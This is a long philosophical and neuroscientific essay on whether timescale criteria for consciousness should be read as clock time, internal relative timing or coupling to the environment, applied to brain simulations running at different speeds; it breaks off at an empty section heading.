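# Clock time or relative timing: what timescale criteria for consciousness require of a brain that runs faster or slower

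## What timescale criteria require, and three ways to read them

A timescale criterion for consciousness is a claim that a system can be conscious only if some process in it lasts, integrates or repeats over a stated span of time. Such claims come mostly from neuroscience, where researchers have measured how long brain activity persists and the periods over which the brain combines its inputs. Some theorists have concluded that these durations are part of what makes the activity conscious. The durations they propose range from about a tenth of a second to several seconds.

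Computer models of the brain make these claims hard to apply. Suppose a criterion requires integration over one second, and an accurate simulation of a brain runs ten times faster than the original. A process that takes the living brain 1 s takes the simulation 0.1 s of clock time, but the simulated neurons fire in the same order and at the same relative intervals, and one second passes on the model's internal clock. Whether the simulation meets the criterion depends on what "one second" means. It might mean a second of clock time, or it might stand in for a proportion, such as fifty times the duration of a single neuron's response to an input, or the time needed to take in several spoken words.

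The choice between these meanings doesn't matter for a healthy person in ordinary surroundings. The brain, the body and the world all run at their usual speeds, so a finding in seconds converts directly into a ratio and back. The meanings give different results only when one of these speeds changes.

### Timescales in the brain

The most common measure in this literature is the intrinsic neural timescale, which is how long a brain region's spontaneous activity stays correlated with itself. To estimate it, researchers record the region while the person rests and correlate the recording with a copy of itself shifted by some lag. The correlation is 1 at zero lag and falls as the lag grows. The autocorrelation window is the lag at which the correlation has fallen to a set level. *The brain and its time*, a review by Golesorkhi, Gomez-Pilar and colleagues (2021), lists several conventions. Studies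 that record the brain's electrical or magnetic fields (EEG and MEG) usually use the lag at which the correlation reaches half its maximum, or 1/e (about 0.37). A variant called ACW-0 uses the lag at which it reaches zero. Some studies with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, use the area under the autocorrelation curve instead.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the correlation decays exponentially with a time constant of 60 ms in a sensory region and 300 ms in a frontal region. At a lag of 40 ms, the correlation is 0.51 in the sensory region and 0.88 in the frontal region. It falls to one half at about 42 ms in the sensory region and 208 ms in the frontal region, so the frontal 50% window is five times as long. A 1/e cut-off gives longer windows, 60 ms and 300 ms, in the same ratio.

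Measurements in real cortex show the same pattern. Golesorkhi and colleagues report that John Murray and his colleagues, using single-cell recordings from non-human primates, found short windows in sensory areas and longer ones in higher-order areas such as the prefrontal cortex. Functional MRI and MEG studies of resting people have also found short windows in sensory and motor regions and long ones in regions that combine information from several senses.

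The absolute length of the windows in humans depends heavily on the instrument. MEG follows activity between roughly 1 and 70 cycles per second and gives windows in milliseconds. The functional MRI studies work with fluctuations between 0.01 and 0.1 cycles per second, each lasting 10 to 100 s, and blood flow smooths the signal, so their windows are far longer. Windows also change with what the person is doing. In one EEG study that Golesorkhi and colleagues describe, healthy subjects' windows shortened when they went from rest to a task, while those of patients with schizophrenia barely did. A criterion that borrowed its figure from these measurements would therefore have to specify the method and the condition, and would probably need a range rather than a single value.

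An integration window is the span within which successive inputs combine into one response or one percept. The neuroscientist Uri Hasson and his colleagues measure a similar span, the temporal receptive window, which is how far back a stimulus can lie and still affect a region's current response. Integration windows describe what a region does with input, whereas intrinsic timescales describe activity that goes on without any. Golesorkhi and colleagues hypothesize that intrinsic timescales largely determine how the brain integrates its inputs or keeps them apart, and they support this with simulations and data from several species.

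The theory that leans on these durations most heavily is the temporo-spatial theory of consciousness, which Georg Northoff, a neuroscientist and philosopher at the University of Ottawa, has developed with colleagues. They hold that a stimulus becomes conscious by interacting with activity that was already under way in the brain when it arrived, and that the slower rhythms in this activity stretch the stimulus beyond its own brief duration. Northoff and Zilio (2022), in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales*, distinguish three forms of integration by their length:

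- Over 100 to 300 ms the brain combines inputs into a single content, such as the sight of a blue book.
- Over 300 ms to 3 s it relates contents to one another. (Elsewhere in the paper the upper limit is one second.) Someone who hears that "the mouse in my office is dead" learns only from the last word which kind of mouse to picture.
- Beyond 3 s it embeds contents in the continuous stream of consciousness. Northoff and Zilio attach no fixed upper limit to the stream, and they cite other researchers' estimates of 30 s and even 100 s for the reach of a person's sense of the present.

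The theory also gives a role to alignment, the matching of a brain's own dynamics to the timing of events in the body or the environment. For example, slow cortical activity can synchronize with a musical beat. Golesorkhi, Northoff, Zilio and colleagues also include a broader match between the statistical structure of the brain's activity over time and that of its inputs. Part of the theory's appeal is that researchers have reported altered timescales in unconscious patients.

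A theory can include a duration without requiring it. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and his colleagues, identifies consciousness with the way a physical system's parts jointly constrain its own past and future states, a property they call cause-effect power. Its proponents also arrive at 100 to 300 ms for human experience, because they look for the timescale at which a system's cause-effect power is greatest and expect the maximum in a human brain to lie in that range. A system built from faster components might have its maximum elsewhere without contradicting the theory. Northoff and Zilio therefore call the figure a contingent consequence of integrated information theory. They contrast it with their own view, on which extension over several overlapping timescales is a fundamental feature of how contents come together, though this leaves open which unit to measure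 that extension in.

### Clock time, simulated time and how fast simulations run

Most large brain models advance in small steps. At each step, the program updates the state of every neuron, identifies which neurons have fired, sends their spikes across the machine, and adds the effects to the receiving neurons. It then moves a counter forward by a fixed amount, often 0.1 ms. Simulated time is the total on this counter, while clock time is the time that passes on a physical clock beside the machine.

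The speed factor, k, is the number of simulated seconds that pass per second of clock time. The simulation runs in real time at k = 1 and ten times faster at k = 10. A process that lasts *s* simulated seconds takes *s*/*k* seconds of clock time. In the invented example above, the 42 ms and 208 ms windows would take 4.2 ms and 20.8 ms at k = 10, and 4.2 s and 20.8 s at k = 1/100. The counter inside the simulation would show 42 ms and 208 ms in both cases. Engineers usually quote the inverse of k. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, define the real-time factor as clock time divided by simulated time, so a real-time factor of 20 means k = 1/20.

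The largest brain models run much slower than real time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, which took 65 s, 78.8 s or 118.8 s to compute one second of brain time, depending on how often the neurons fired. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.13 million neurons, ran about 15 times slower than real time. GeekWire (2025) reported that a more detailed model of the whole mouse cortex ran 32 times slower than real time on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, and quoted one of its builders, Anton Arkhipov, as saying that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower. The biggest run so far, reported in *CerebroSim*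 (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), covered 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but k can't be calculated from its headline figures, which are for computing throughput and scaling.

Small models can run much faster than biological speed. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, reached k = 22.7 with a model of about 77,000 neurons, the circuitry beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface. The BrainScaleS-2 chip does not use a step-by-step program. Instead, the voltages in its 512 analogue circuits obey the equations of a model neuron, with much shorter time constants. *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a study that ran the chip at 1,000 times biological speed. Simulated time on such a chip is clock time multiplied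 by a conversion factor.

The value of k need not stay constant during a run. In the human-scale model of Lu and colleagues, a rise in average firing from about 7 to about 30 spikes per second nearly halved the speed, so a burst of activity in such a model would take longer by the clock than a quiet spell of the same simulated length. The square-millimetre circuit, a standard benchmark for years, has run on machines at speeds from 20 times slower than real time to 22.7 times faster. Engineers validate a run by comparing its firing rates, correlations and intervals between spikes with reference data, all in simulated time. For neuroscience, then, a fast run and a slow run of the model count as the same activity, but whether they would count as the same for consciousness is disputed.

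### The clock, internal and coupling readings

On the *clock reading*, which takes the words literally, a system satisfies a timescale criterion only if the process takes the stated number of seconds of clock time. The stated figure can be a minimum or a band, and the two are easy to confuse. A slow brain can meet a minimum of 100 ms but fail a band of 100 to 300 ms because its process takes too long. A change of speed can also move the duration of one process into the range the theory gives for another. At k = 10, the relating of contents to one another, which takes 300 ms to 3 s in a person, takes 30 to 300 ms, and most of that falls inside the 100 to 300 ms that Northoff and Zilio give for forming a single content. At k = 1/100, forming a single content takes 10 to 30 s, well into the range of the stream of consciousness.

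On the *internal reading*, a system satisfies the criterion if the timing of the process stands in the right ratios to the timing of the system's other processes. The relevant comparisons might include a neuron's membrane response time, the signal delay between regions, or the autocorrelation windows of different areas, like the fivefold difference in the example. A uniform change of speed multiplies every rate by the same k, so it preserves these ratios. A simulation can still fail, however. Lu and colleagues left the delays between neurons out of their model, so some of its internal ratios differ from a brain's at any speed. A machine that sped up the cortex but not the thalamus, the relay through which most sensory signals reach it, would also fail.

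On the *coupling reading*, a system satisfies the criterion if the duration of the process stands in the right ratios to the durations of events in the environment the system interacts with, which for a brain includes the body. For example, an integration window of 100 to 300 ms would matter because it is about the right size to take in one spoken syllable, which lasts around 200 ms. The environment need not be physical, since a simulated brain may exchange all its signals with a simulated world.

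Parts of the temporo-spatial theory point towards each of these readings. Its ranges are given in milliseconds, its hierarchy of shorter and longer windows is a set of ratios, and alignment is a relation between a brain and its surroundings. A theorist could also combine readings, for example by requiring both the right internal ratios and the right coupling to the surroundings.

### Four test cases

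Four cases distinguish the readings. In each, the simulation is accurate and anything else consciousness might need is present, so only the timing is in doubt.

- Case A: a brain, its body and its world, all simulated together at k = 10.
- Case B: a simulated brain at k = 10 that receives live input from cameras and microphones in the physical world.
- Case C: a simulated brain at k = 1/100 that receives the same kind of live input.
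- Case D: a brain, body and world simulated together at k = 1, which an operator pauses for a year in mid-experience and then resumes.

| Case | Clock reading | Internal reading | Coupling reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all simulated, k = 10 | not met | met | met |
| B: live sensors, k = 10 | not met | met | not met |
| C: live sensors, k = 1/100 | met if the figure is a minimum, not met if it is a band | met | not met |
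| D: paused for a year | depends on whether the pause counts | met | met, unless the sensors are live |

In Case A, the clock reading gives a different result from the other two. Integration that should take 1 s takes 0.1 s, but the simulated syllables also arrive ten times faster, so each still fits its window, and no measurement made inside the simulation would reveal the speed.

In case B the brain runs ten times faster but the world does not. A syllable of 200 ms by the clock lasts 2 s in simulated time, so the brain receives speech at a tenth of its normal speed, and a window of 100 to 300 simulated milliseconds covers only a twentieth to a seventh of a syllable. The brain fails the criterion on the clock and coupling readings, for different reasons, and passes only on the internal reading. Engineers have built something like this on a very small scale. *Real-time processing of analog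 signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (2026) describes a BrainScaleS-2 chip that uses live analogue signals to work out which direction a sound comes from. The chip's builders wanted the mismatch, because circuits that run faster than biology can resolve finer differences in timing.

Case C is closest to what the largest existing models could do, because k = 1/100 lies within the range of speeds that Lu and colleagues reported. The same syllable now lasts 2 ms of simulated time, and a single integration window covers 10 to 30 s of talk, perhaps a short paragraph. The criterion is again met on the internal reading and not met on the coupling reading. On the clock reading, the result depends on the version, because integration that takes 10 s meets a minimum of 100 ms but falls far outside a band that ends at 300 ms.

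It matters in cases B and C that the sensors are live. An engineer could record the speech and play it to the slow brain at a hundredth of normal speed. This would restore the fit between syllable and window, but the brain would fall further and further behind the conversation. After 100 s, it would have received only the first second. The same fix would not work for the fast brain in case B, because it would need sounds that nobody has made yet.

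In case D, the pause makes no difference on the internal reading. The counter shows the usual fraction of a millisecond between the last state before the pause and the first one after it, and every ratio is intact. On the clock reading, the answer depends on whether we count running time or elapsed time. Suppose an act of integration needs one second, and the pause comes halfway through. It takes one second of running time, as it would in a living brain, but it ends more than 31 million seconds after it begins. On the coupling reading, the criterion is met as long as the simulated world stops and restarts with the brain. If the brain were connected to live microphones instead, it would receive the first half of a syllable before the pause and then whatever sound was in the room a year later.

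## The case that only relative timing counts

On the internal reading, a simulated brain meets the criterion in all four test cases, whatever its speed. The argument for this reading rests partly on an undisputed mathematical result that uniformly changing a system's speed changes only how long its activity takes by an outside clock. It also relies on the disputed claim that consciousness depends only on what stays the same.

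### What a change of speed preserves

Let x be the complete state of a brain at one moment, including the voltage of every neuron, the strength of every synapse and anything else that affects what happens next. Let u be the input from outside. If the brain follows fixed laws, its state changes according to an equation of the form

dx/dt = F(x, u(t)),

where F gives the rate of change for each combination of state and input. Now define a second history, y(t) = x(kt), which runs through the first one k times as fast. After one second, y is in the state that x reaches after k seconds. By the chain rule of calculus,

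dy/dt = k F(x(kt), u(kt)) = k F(y, u(kt)).

This equation describes a system whose rates of change are all k times as large and whose input arrives k times as fast. If it starts in the same state as the original, it passes through the same states in the same order. Suppose the original reaches state A after 1 s, state B after 3 s and state C after 4 s. At k = 10, the fast system reaches them after 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 s. The step from A to B still takes twice as long as the step from B to C.

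For the system to go through the same series of states, its input has to speed up by the same factor. If u arrives at its ordinary rate, the equation becomes dy/dt = k F(y, u(t)), and the system generally goes through different states. A brain simulated together with its world meets this condition automatically, but a fast brain that gets its input from live cameras doesn't. The coupling reading builds on that mismatch.

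The result holds for every starting state and every input, so it covers what the system would have done as well as what it did. Disturbing the original system in state B would have sent it on a different course. The same disturbance would send the fast system on that same course, shortened in proportion. This matters for theories based on how a system would respond to interventions as well as on its actual activity.

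The result still holds for real brains, which have signal delays and random noise, if both are rescaled. A signal that takes 10 ms to travel between two regions must take 1 ms at k = 10. The effects of noise build up with the square root of time, so the noise in a system running k times as fast must be stronger by a factor of √k, or about 3.2 at k = 10. Speeding up a simple noisy process tenfold without strengthening the noise would reduce the variance of its fluctuations to a tenth of its usual value, and the fast system would no longer be a copy. A step-by-step simulation avoids this problem because it adds its noise per unit of simulated time.

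For example, suppose a process's correlation with its own past decays exponentially with a time constant of 200 ms, which gives it a 50% autocorrelation window of 200 ms × ln 2, or about 139 ms. The process runs in neurons with a membrane time constant of 20 ms, which is how long a neuron's voltage takes to fall to 1/e of its peak after a brief input. At k = 10, the process's time constant is 20 ms, its window is 13.9 ms and the membrane time constant is 2 ms. At either speed, the process's time constant equals 10 membrane time constants and its window equals about 6.9.

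If a theory requires a window of at least 100 ms, the process passes at normal speed but fails at any k above 1.39. If the theory instead requires a window of at least five membrane time constants, the process passes at every speed.

The same arithmetic sorts the measures that neuroscientists commonly report. The figures below are illustrative.

| Measure | At k = 1 | At k = 10 | Unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
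| 50% autocorrelation window | 139 ms | 13.9 ms | no |
| Frequency of a rhythm | 10 Hz | 100 Hz | no |
| Average firing rate | 5 spikes per second | 50 spikes per second | no |
| Window divided by membrane time constant | 6.9 | 6.9 | yes |
| Ratio between two frequency bands | 40 Hz / 5 Hz = 8 | 400 Hz / 50 Hz = 8 | yes |
| Order of the regional hierarchy | frontal windows longer than sensory | frontal windows longer than sensory | yes |
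| Power-law exponent | 1 | 1 | yes |

Speeding up a brain changes quantities that include a unit of time but not pure numbers. The least obvious of these pure numbers is the power-law exponent, which describes how steeply the power of brain activity falls from slow fluctuations to fast ones. If power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, a signal sped up k times has power proportional to k^(β−1)/f^β, so the curve moves up or down but keeps its slope. An investigator could still measure a different exponent in a fast brain. If the brain runs ten times faster, activity that lay between 0.01 and 0.1 Hz now lies between 0.1 and 1 Hz, so a fit over the old range would cover a different part of the spectrum, which may have another slope.

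The best-known finding about intrinsic timescales, that they lengthen from sensory to frontal areas, stays true when the brain's speed changes. The ranges in the temporo-spatial theory are in milliseconds, so they don't stay true, although a theorist could convert them to multiples of the membrane time constant. If that constant is 20 ms, for instance, 100 to 300 ms is 5 to 15 membrane time constants. Recordings from ordinary brains can't show which version is right, because any such recording gives both numbers.

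### Organizational invariance

The best-known argument that consciousness depends only on relative timing comes from David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). His principle of organizational invariance holds that if a system is conscious, any system with the same fine-grained functional organization has exactly the same kind of experiences. A functional organization consists of components, the possible states of each, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the input. This definition does not specify how long a transition takes. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers extends the idea from experience to the mind in general, which he describes as rooted in patterns of causal organization that a computation can specify.

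To defend the principle, Chalmers supposes that a silicon duplicate of his brain has the same organization but no experience. He then imagines a series of systems between himself and the duplicate, in which chips replace neurons one at a time. Each chip responds to every input just as the neuron it replaced did, so the organization never changes, yet on this supposition experience must disappear somewhere along the series.

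If consciousness disappears all at once, changing a single neuron can switch a whole field of consciousness on and off, and Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with such a break. If it fades, an intermediate system, which Chalmers calls Joe, reasons as well as anyone but is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers imagines Joe at a basketball game, exclaiming over the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing something like tepid pink and murky brown. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that the duplicate was conscious all along.

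In his second argument, Chalmers supposes that silicon produces a blue experience where neurons produce a red one. He imagines a silicon copy of a small part of his brain, up to about a tenth of it, installed beside the original with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch would change his experience of the apple on his desk from red to blue and back, but he would notice nothing, because his organization is the same either way. He says both arguments show that the alternatives are implausible, but he doesn't claim to have proved the principle.

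*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives a stricter account of when two systems have the same organization. The systems' states, inputs, possible interventions and readouts must correspond one-to-one, and the mapping must preserve every transition, including those that would follow interventions nobody makes. Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this structure, two matching systems have the same conscious properties, though they acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions.

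Kanai and Ma's formal treatment covers systems that move in discrete steps. These steps have no duration, so a fast run and a slow run of the same program match automatically. Kanai and Ma leave the extension to continuous time open. They also allow that consciousness might depend on features such as energy flow or temporal continuity, in which case a copy would have to reproduce those too.

### Replacement parts have to keep pace

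The replacement argument has fewer implications for speed than it appears to, because each new part has to work with the old ones. Suppose a chip computes its neuron's response ten times as fast as the neuron did, so that a spike due after 10 ms leaves after 1 ms. The neighbouring neurons still work at their usual rate, so the early spike changes what they do. To prevent this, an engineer would have to delay each spike by 9 ms, and the chip and its delay together would then run at ordinary speed. A chip that is too slow can't be fixed by adding a delay. The series of replacements that starts with a living brain therefore ends with a silicon brain that runs at ordinary speed (k = 1).

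The definitions don't settle whether a fast copy counts as the same system. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) requires two systems with the same organization to be in corresponding states at corresponding times. A copy at k = 10 qualifies if second 10 of the original may correspond to second 1 of the copy, but not if corresponding times must be the same times on the clock.

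Chalmers concedes that nobody can swap circuits between systems that run at very different speeds and expect them to work normally. He therefore changes the speed of one whole system before swapping circuits, which shows that silicon and neurons are equivalent at any speed they share. This doesn't show that a system is equivalent to a faster copy of itself. For that, the argument also needs the speed premise, that a conscious system keeps its experience when all its processes and its input speed up or slow down by the same factor.

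One of Chalmers's own examples also needs the premise. He extends the replacement series to tiny people who each do the work of one neuron. They then take on each other's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single person does all the work. Chalmers argues that the system still has experiences if the causal organization survives among the marks on paper. But unless that person works extremely fast, the series has changed the system's speed as well as its material. Someone who took one second to update each of 86 billion neurons, in steps of 0.1 ms, would need 8.6 × 10^14 s, or about 27 million years, to work through one second of experience.

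### Does experience survive a uniform change of speed?

Chalmers defends the speed premise only briefly, saying it would be "quite arbitrary" for a change of speed to invert the qualities of experience when nothing else could. That is a fair point against someone who already accepts that the material doesn't matter, but it is weak against a theorist with a physical reason to think that speed matters, such as a mechanism that works only at certain frequencies.

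His method suggests a better argument. An operator could simulate a brain, body and world together and raise k from 1 to 10 in 232 steps of 1%. The rescaling result implies that the simulated person would go through the same states as she would at constant speed. She would make the same remarks about the basketball game and, if someone in the simulation asked, would say that nothing had changed.

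Suppose a theory requires a process to last at least 100 ms by the clock, and in her brain it normally takes 250 ms. The process becomes too short once k exceeds 2.5. If her experience stops abruptly there, a small increase in speed is enough to end it. If it fades around that point, she goes through a stage like Joe's, reporting vivid colours while experiencing faint ones.

The dial even avoids one of Chalmers's worries, because it replaces no part of the brain. He limits how much of the brain the switch can replace, because replacing half of it might create a new person, who couldn't be expected to notice a difference.

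But the argument has the same weaknesses as the original. Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, offers a way out of Chalmers's dilemma based on the vagueness of words such as "brain". He suggests that halfway through the replacement, it may be indeterminate whether the system still has the original vivid experience, but determinate that it has no other experience. The system would then never have a faint experience to be wrong about, and there would be no precise neuron whose replacement ends its experience. He assumes that each experience corresponds to one pattern of activity across the whole brain, so losing part of the neural material doesn't leave a weaker experience.

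A defender of the clock reading could also appeal to vagueness. It might be vague whether 95 ms is long enough, and then it would be indeterminate whether the person is conscious at a speed where the process takes 95 ms. The brain-wide pattern stays the same as the speed changes, so again she would have no fainter experience to misreport.

Mogensen also reports that the philosopher Ned Block objects to calling Joe fully rational, because the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are misfiring. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organization is intact assumes that only the organization matters. The same reply applies to the person on the dial.

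The speed premise is therefore about as plausible as organizational invariance. Someone who accepts Chalmers's argument at k = 1 would need a special reason to reject the argument from the dial, and objections to the first argument can also be raised against the second.

Even with the premise, functionalism doesn't directly imply the internal reading. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, include physical time among 14 objections to the idea that digital systems could be conscious. They note that the standard theory of computation identifies a computation by its steps, regardless of how long each step takes. But they cite work on real-time computing, in which correct timing is part of the task. A program that fires a car's airbag two seconds after the crash has failed, even if every step was correct. Campero and colleagues think a functionalist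 could build timing into the relevant organization and keep the spirit of the view. But the crash sets the airbag's deadline, so a functionalist who took this route would be moving towards the coupling reading.

### Time dilation

Special relativity seems to offer a quick argument for the internal reading. A moving clock runs slow by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed relative to the observer and c is the speed of light. At 0.866 of light speed, v²/c² is 0.75 and the factor is 2.

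Suppose a passenger passes the Earth at that speed, and forming a single conscious content requires a process lasting 100 to 300 ms. The process in the passenger's brain takes 200 ms by the ship's clock but 400 ms by clocks on Earth, which is outside that range. Nobody would conclude that the passenger is unconscious. Because motion is relative, the same process in the brains of people on Earth takes 400 ms by the ship's clock. If duration in any observer's frame could decide whether someone is conscious, the passenger and the people on Earth would each be conscious by their own clocks and unconscious by the other's.

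*Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik, 2011) started a forum discussion that reached a similar point about the moral weight of experience. A commenter, DanielLC, observed that total subjective time is the same in every reference frame, while total "objective" time depends on who is measuring. Tomasik replied that only subjective time matters, because time is relevant only for what a brain can do in it.

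The argument shows that duration in another observer's frame is irrelevant to whether a system is conscious. But it doesn't refute the careful version of the clock reading, which measures duration with a clock beside the system. By a clock on Earth, the process takes 400 ms both in the passenger's brain and in a simulated brain that runs at k = 1/2 on a desk. Relativity slows everything on the ship by the same factor, so the passenger's wristwatch shows 200 ms. The simulation slows only the brain, so a watch beside the computer shows 400 ms. A defender of the clock reading can therefore consistently say that the passenger meets the criterion and the simulation fails it.

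The comparison does show that defenders of the clock reading also rely on a ratio. Physicists define the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from caesium atoms, so a process that lasts 200 ms lasts about 1.84 billion of those periods. Clock time therefore compares the brain with a kind of atom that plays no part in its activity. The ship preserves this ratio, and a simulation at k = 10 cuts it to a tenth. Supporters of the internal reading can fairly ask why this ratio should matter to a mind. Any good answer would have to name physical processes that affect the system and whose pace doesn't change with k.

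### Intuitions about very slow minds

Much of the resistance to the internal reading arises because it seems absurd to credit very slow systems with experience. The usual example is Block's nation of China. Block imagined the people of China together doing for an artificial body what neurons do for a human one. He used the case against functionalism because it is hard to believe that the nation as a whole would feel anything.

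In *The China Brain*, Block considers the objection that the system would work too slowly to detect ordinary events before they had passed. He replies that "it is hard to see why the system's time scale should matter." Campero and colleagues ask whether the case shows, after all, that the spacing and timing of processes must meet certain constraints.

Kanai and Ma suggest that many bizarre systems fail to match a brain, and they list "temporal density" among the things such systems may lack. Density could be counted per second of clock time or per integration window. If the nation ran at k = 1/1000, its density would be too low by the first measure, at a thousandth of a brain's events per second, but the same as a brain's by the second.

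The nation's slowness also misleads anyone who tries to picture it. At k = 1/1000, a visitor who watched for ten seconds would see the equivalent of ten milliseconds of brain activity, and ten milliseconds of activity in a living brain wouldn't look much like thinking either.

Psychologists have found that how fast something moves affects how willing people are to see a mind in it. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) first asked 240 people in three groups to rate 22 targets, including rocks, vines, sloths, wolves, hummingbirds and humans, on how fast they move and how much they appear to have a mind. In every group, the further a target's speed was from human speed, the lower its mind rating tended to be, with average correlations of −0.50, −0.44 and −0.63. Among the targets with brains, a hump-shaped curve accounted for 37% of the variation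 in mind ratings and a straight line for 6%. An animal's brain weight didn't predict its mind rating.

People have beliefs about wolves and sloths apart from their speed, so the second study used unfamiliar targets. The researchers showed 63 students short films of robots, moving shapes and action figures at three speeds. The medium version roughly matched the rhythm of human walking, the slow versions ran at 7% to 45% of that speed, and the fast ones ran at 2.5 to 8 times that speed. After each film, the students rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent the target seemed. The targets seemed to have more of a mind when they moved at about human pace. The ratings also showed a linear trend from slow to fast, so the two extremes were not rated equally.

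In the fourth study, the most useful here, Morewedge and colleagues changed the apparent speed of a purple blob by speeding up or slowing down the animated people in the background, and the bias appeared again. Viewers saw more or less mind in the same blob depending on how fast the figures behind it moved, so they were not responding to anything inside the blob.

The researchers explain the bias by its usefulness. Guessing intentions is useful with things that move at about one's own pace, but an animal that is much too fast can't be caught or avoided, and one that is much too slow is easy to outmanoeuvre whatever it intends. On this account, people could be expected to doubt that a very slow mind exists whether or not it does, so their doubt is poor evidence against it.

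The experiments are limited evidence on this point. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, suggest that people may think better of others who move at average speed, without perceiving more mind in them. The films covered a much narrower range of speeds than k = 1/1000, and a quick rating of a robot is not a considered judgement about a simulated brain. A biased intuition can also be right. And the bias may explain little of the reaction to the nation of China, since many people would probably still doubt that a nation could feel anything if its citizens passed messages at the speed of neurons.

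The objection that Block answered also included the complaint that nobody could converse with the system or play bridge with it. This complaint is about the system's speed relative to whoever it interacts with. An opponent who thought as slowly as the system could play bridge with it, although a single hand might take several days.

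## The case that a mind must keep pace with its surroundings

The objection that nobody could play bridge with Block's nation of China points towards the coupling reading, under which a brain fails a timescale criterion if it runs at the wrong speed for its surroundings.

On this view, a duration in the brain is long or short only relative to the events the brain deals with. A time window that fits a spoken syllable would be too short to be useful to someone whose companions took an hour to say each word. If the brain's time windows contribute to consciousness by grouping events into portions of the right size, their length matters only relative to those events.

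Some evidence suggests that the brain adjusts its timescales to what it hears. In *From Speech Semantics to Brain Activity*, Kumar, Klar and colleagues (2025) analysed functional MRI recordings of 182 young adults watching clips from Hollywood films. They derived two signals from the dialogue, one for how abstract each word was and one for how closely each sentence resembled the next in meaning. They tracked how the autocorrelation windows of these signals, and of the viewers' brain activity, lengthened and shortened during the film. Changes in the speech windows helped predict later changes in the brain's windows, beyond what the brain's own past predicted. The raw signals did not show this relation. Because all the viewers were awake, the result is evidence that this coupling occurs in ordinary listening, but it leaves open whether consciousness requires it.

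### An argument from shared timescales

Northoff and a co-author went further in 2024, with an argument that AI lacks subjectivity because it shares no timescales with the world. It has ten steps:

1. Human beings have a basic form of subjectivity.
2. It appears in two features of experience, which always comes from some perspective and always feels like one's own ("mineness").
3. Both features depend on having a point of view.
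4. At its most basic level, a point of view is a relation in time between the self and the world, which the brain sets up through its timescales.
5. Studies that link the brain's timescales to the sense of self support step 4.
6. AI does not have such timescales.
7. So AI cannot stand in this relation to the world.
8. So AI lacks the basic level of a point of view.
9. So AI has neither perspective nor mineness.
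10. So AI shows no sign of basic subjectivity.

The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 6. For the conclusion to follow, step 4 has to mean that nothing can have a point of view without this relation in time. If the relation is only how humans get a point of view, a machine might get one differently. Northoff and his co-author accept that their argument fails for anyone who denies that perspective and mineness presuppose a point of view. They also limit the conclusion to current AI.

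The studies in step 5 don't establish the strong version of step 4. Huang and colleagues used functional MRI, and Wolff and colleagues used EEG, to measure the power-law exponent of people's brain activity at rest. In both studies, people with relatively stronger slow fluctuations scored higher on a questionnaire about private self-consciousness. Smith and colleagues found longer autocorrelation windows when people listened to a story about themselves than when the story was about something else. The participants were conscious in all these comparisons, which therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the relation is missing altogether. Northoff and his co-author add that the exponent is abnormal in people who have lost consciousness. But anaesthesia and brain injury disturb the brain's internal dynamics as well as its contact with the world, so we can't tell from these patients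 which of the two matters.

Step 6 rests largely on objections to AI that have little to do with duration. Northoff and his co-author point out that the Go program AlphaGo couldn't play chess, that an artificial network's connections stay fixed after training, and that AI has no body. None of this applies to an accurate simulation of a brain and body, which has the whole hierarchy of windows (each a tenth as long at k = 10) and keeps learning as the original would. So whether the argument applies to a simulated brain depends on what "sharing timescales with the world" means.

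The argument points two ways on that question. Huang and Wolff, with their colleagues, found that the sense of self was associated with the balance between slow and fast activity, and that neither slow nor fast power alone predicted it. This evidence fits the internal reading, because the balance is a ratio and the power-law exponent stays the same when a brain speeds up. Yet Northoff and his co-author fault AI systems for often running on faster timescales than the brain and for lacking alignment with the world. That complaint makes sense only if speed matters, either by the clock or relative to the surroundings. A simulated brain at k = 10 would keep the balance that Huang, Wolff and their colleagues linked to the sense of self, while running at a speed that Northoff and his co-author object to.

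### Same shape or same speed?

The idea of alignment is ambiguous in the same way. Golesorkhi and colleagues compare the brain and its environment to Russian dolls, with the brain's hierarchy of timescales nested inside the environment's much larger one. The dolls have the same shape but different sizes. The match is scale-free, meaning that the pattern of slow and fast fluctuations looks alike at every magnification. If alignment required only this, a change in the brain's speed would do no harm, because a doll shrunk to a tenth of its size keeps its shape.

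Northoff and his co-author add a second ingredient, the range of timescales that the brain and the world share. In their view, a wider shared range lets the self extend further into the world. Speed affects this range gradually. In an invented example, a brain's processes last from 10 ms to 100 s, and the events that matter to it cover the same range, four factors of ten. At k = 10 the processes last from 1 ms to 10 s, and three of the four factors still overlap. At k = 1/100 they last from 1 s to almost three hours, and two still overlap. The overlap would disappear only if the brain ran about 10,000 times faster or slower than normal.

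Bats are a better comparison than AlphaGo for a brain whose timescales only partly overlap with those of its surroundings. They hear ultrasonic frequencies that people can't, and Northoff and his co-author conclude that a bat's point of view differs from a human one, not that either species lacks one. A fast brain picks up millisecond events that a living brain misses, and loses track of some slow ones. By the same reasoning, it too would have a different point of view.

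### Locking to a rhythm

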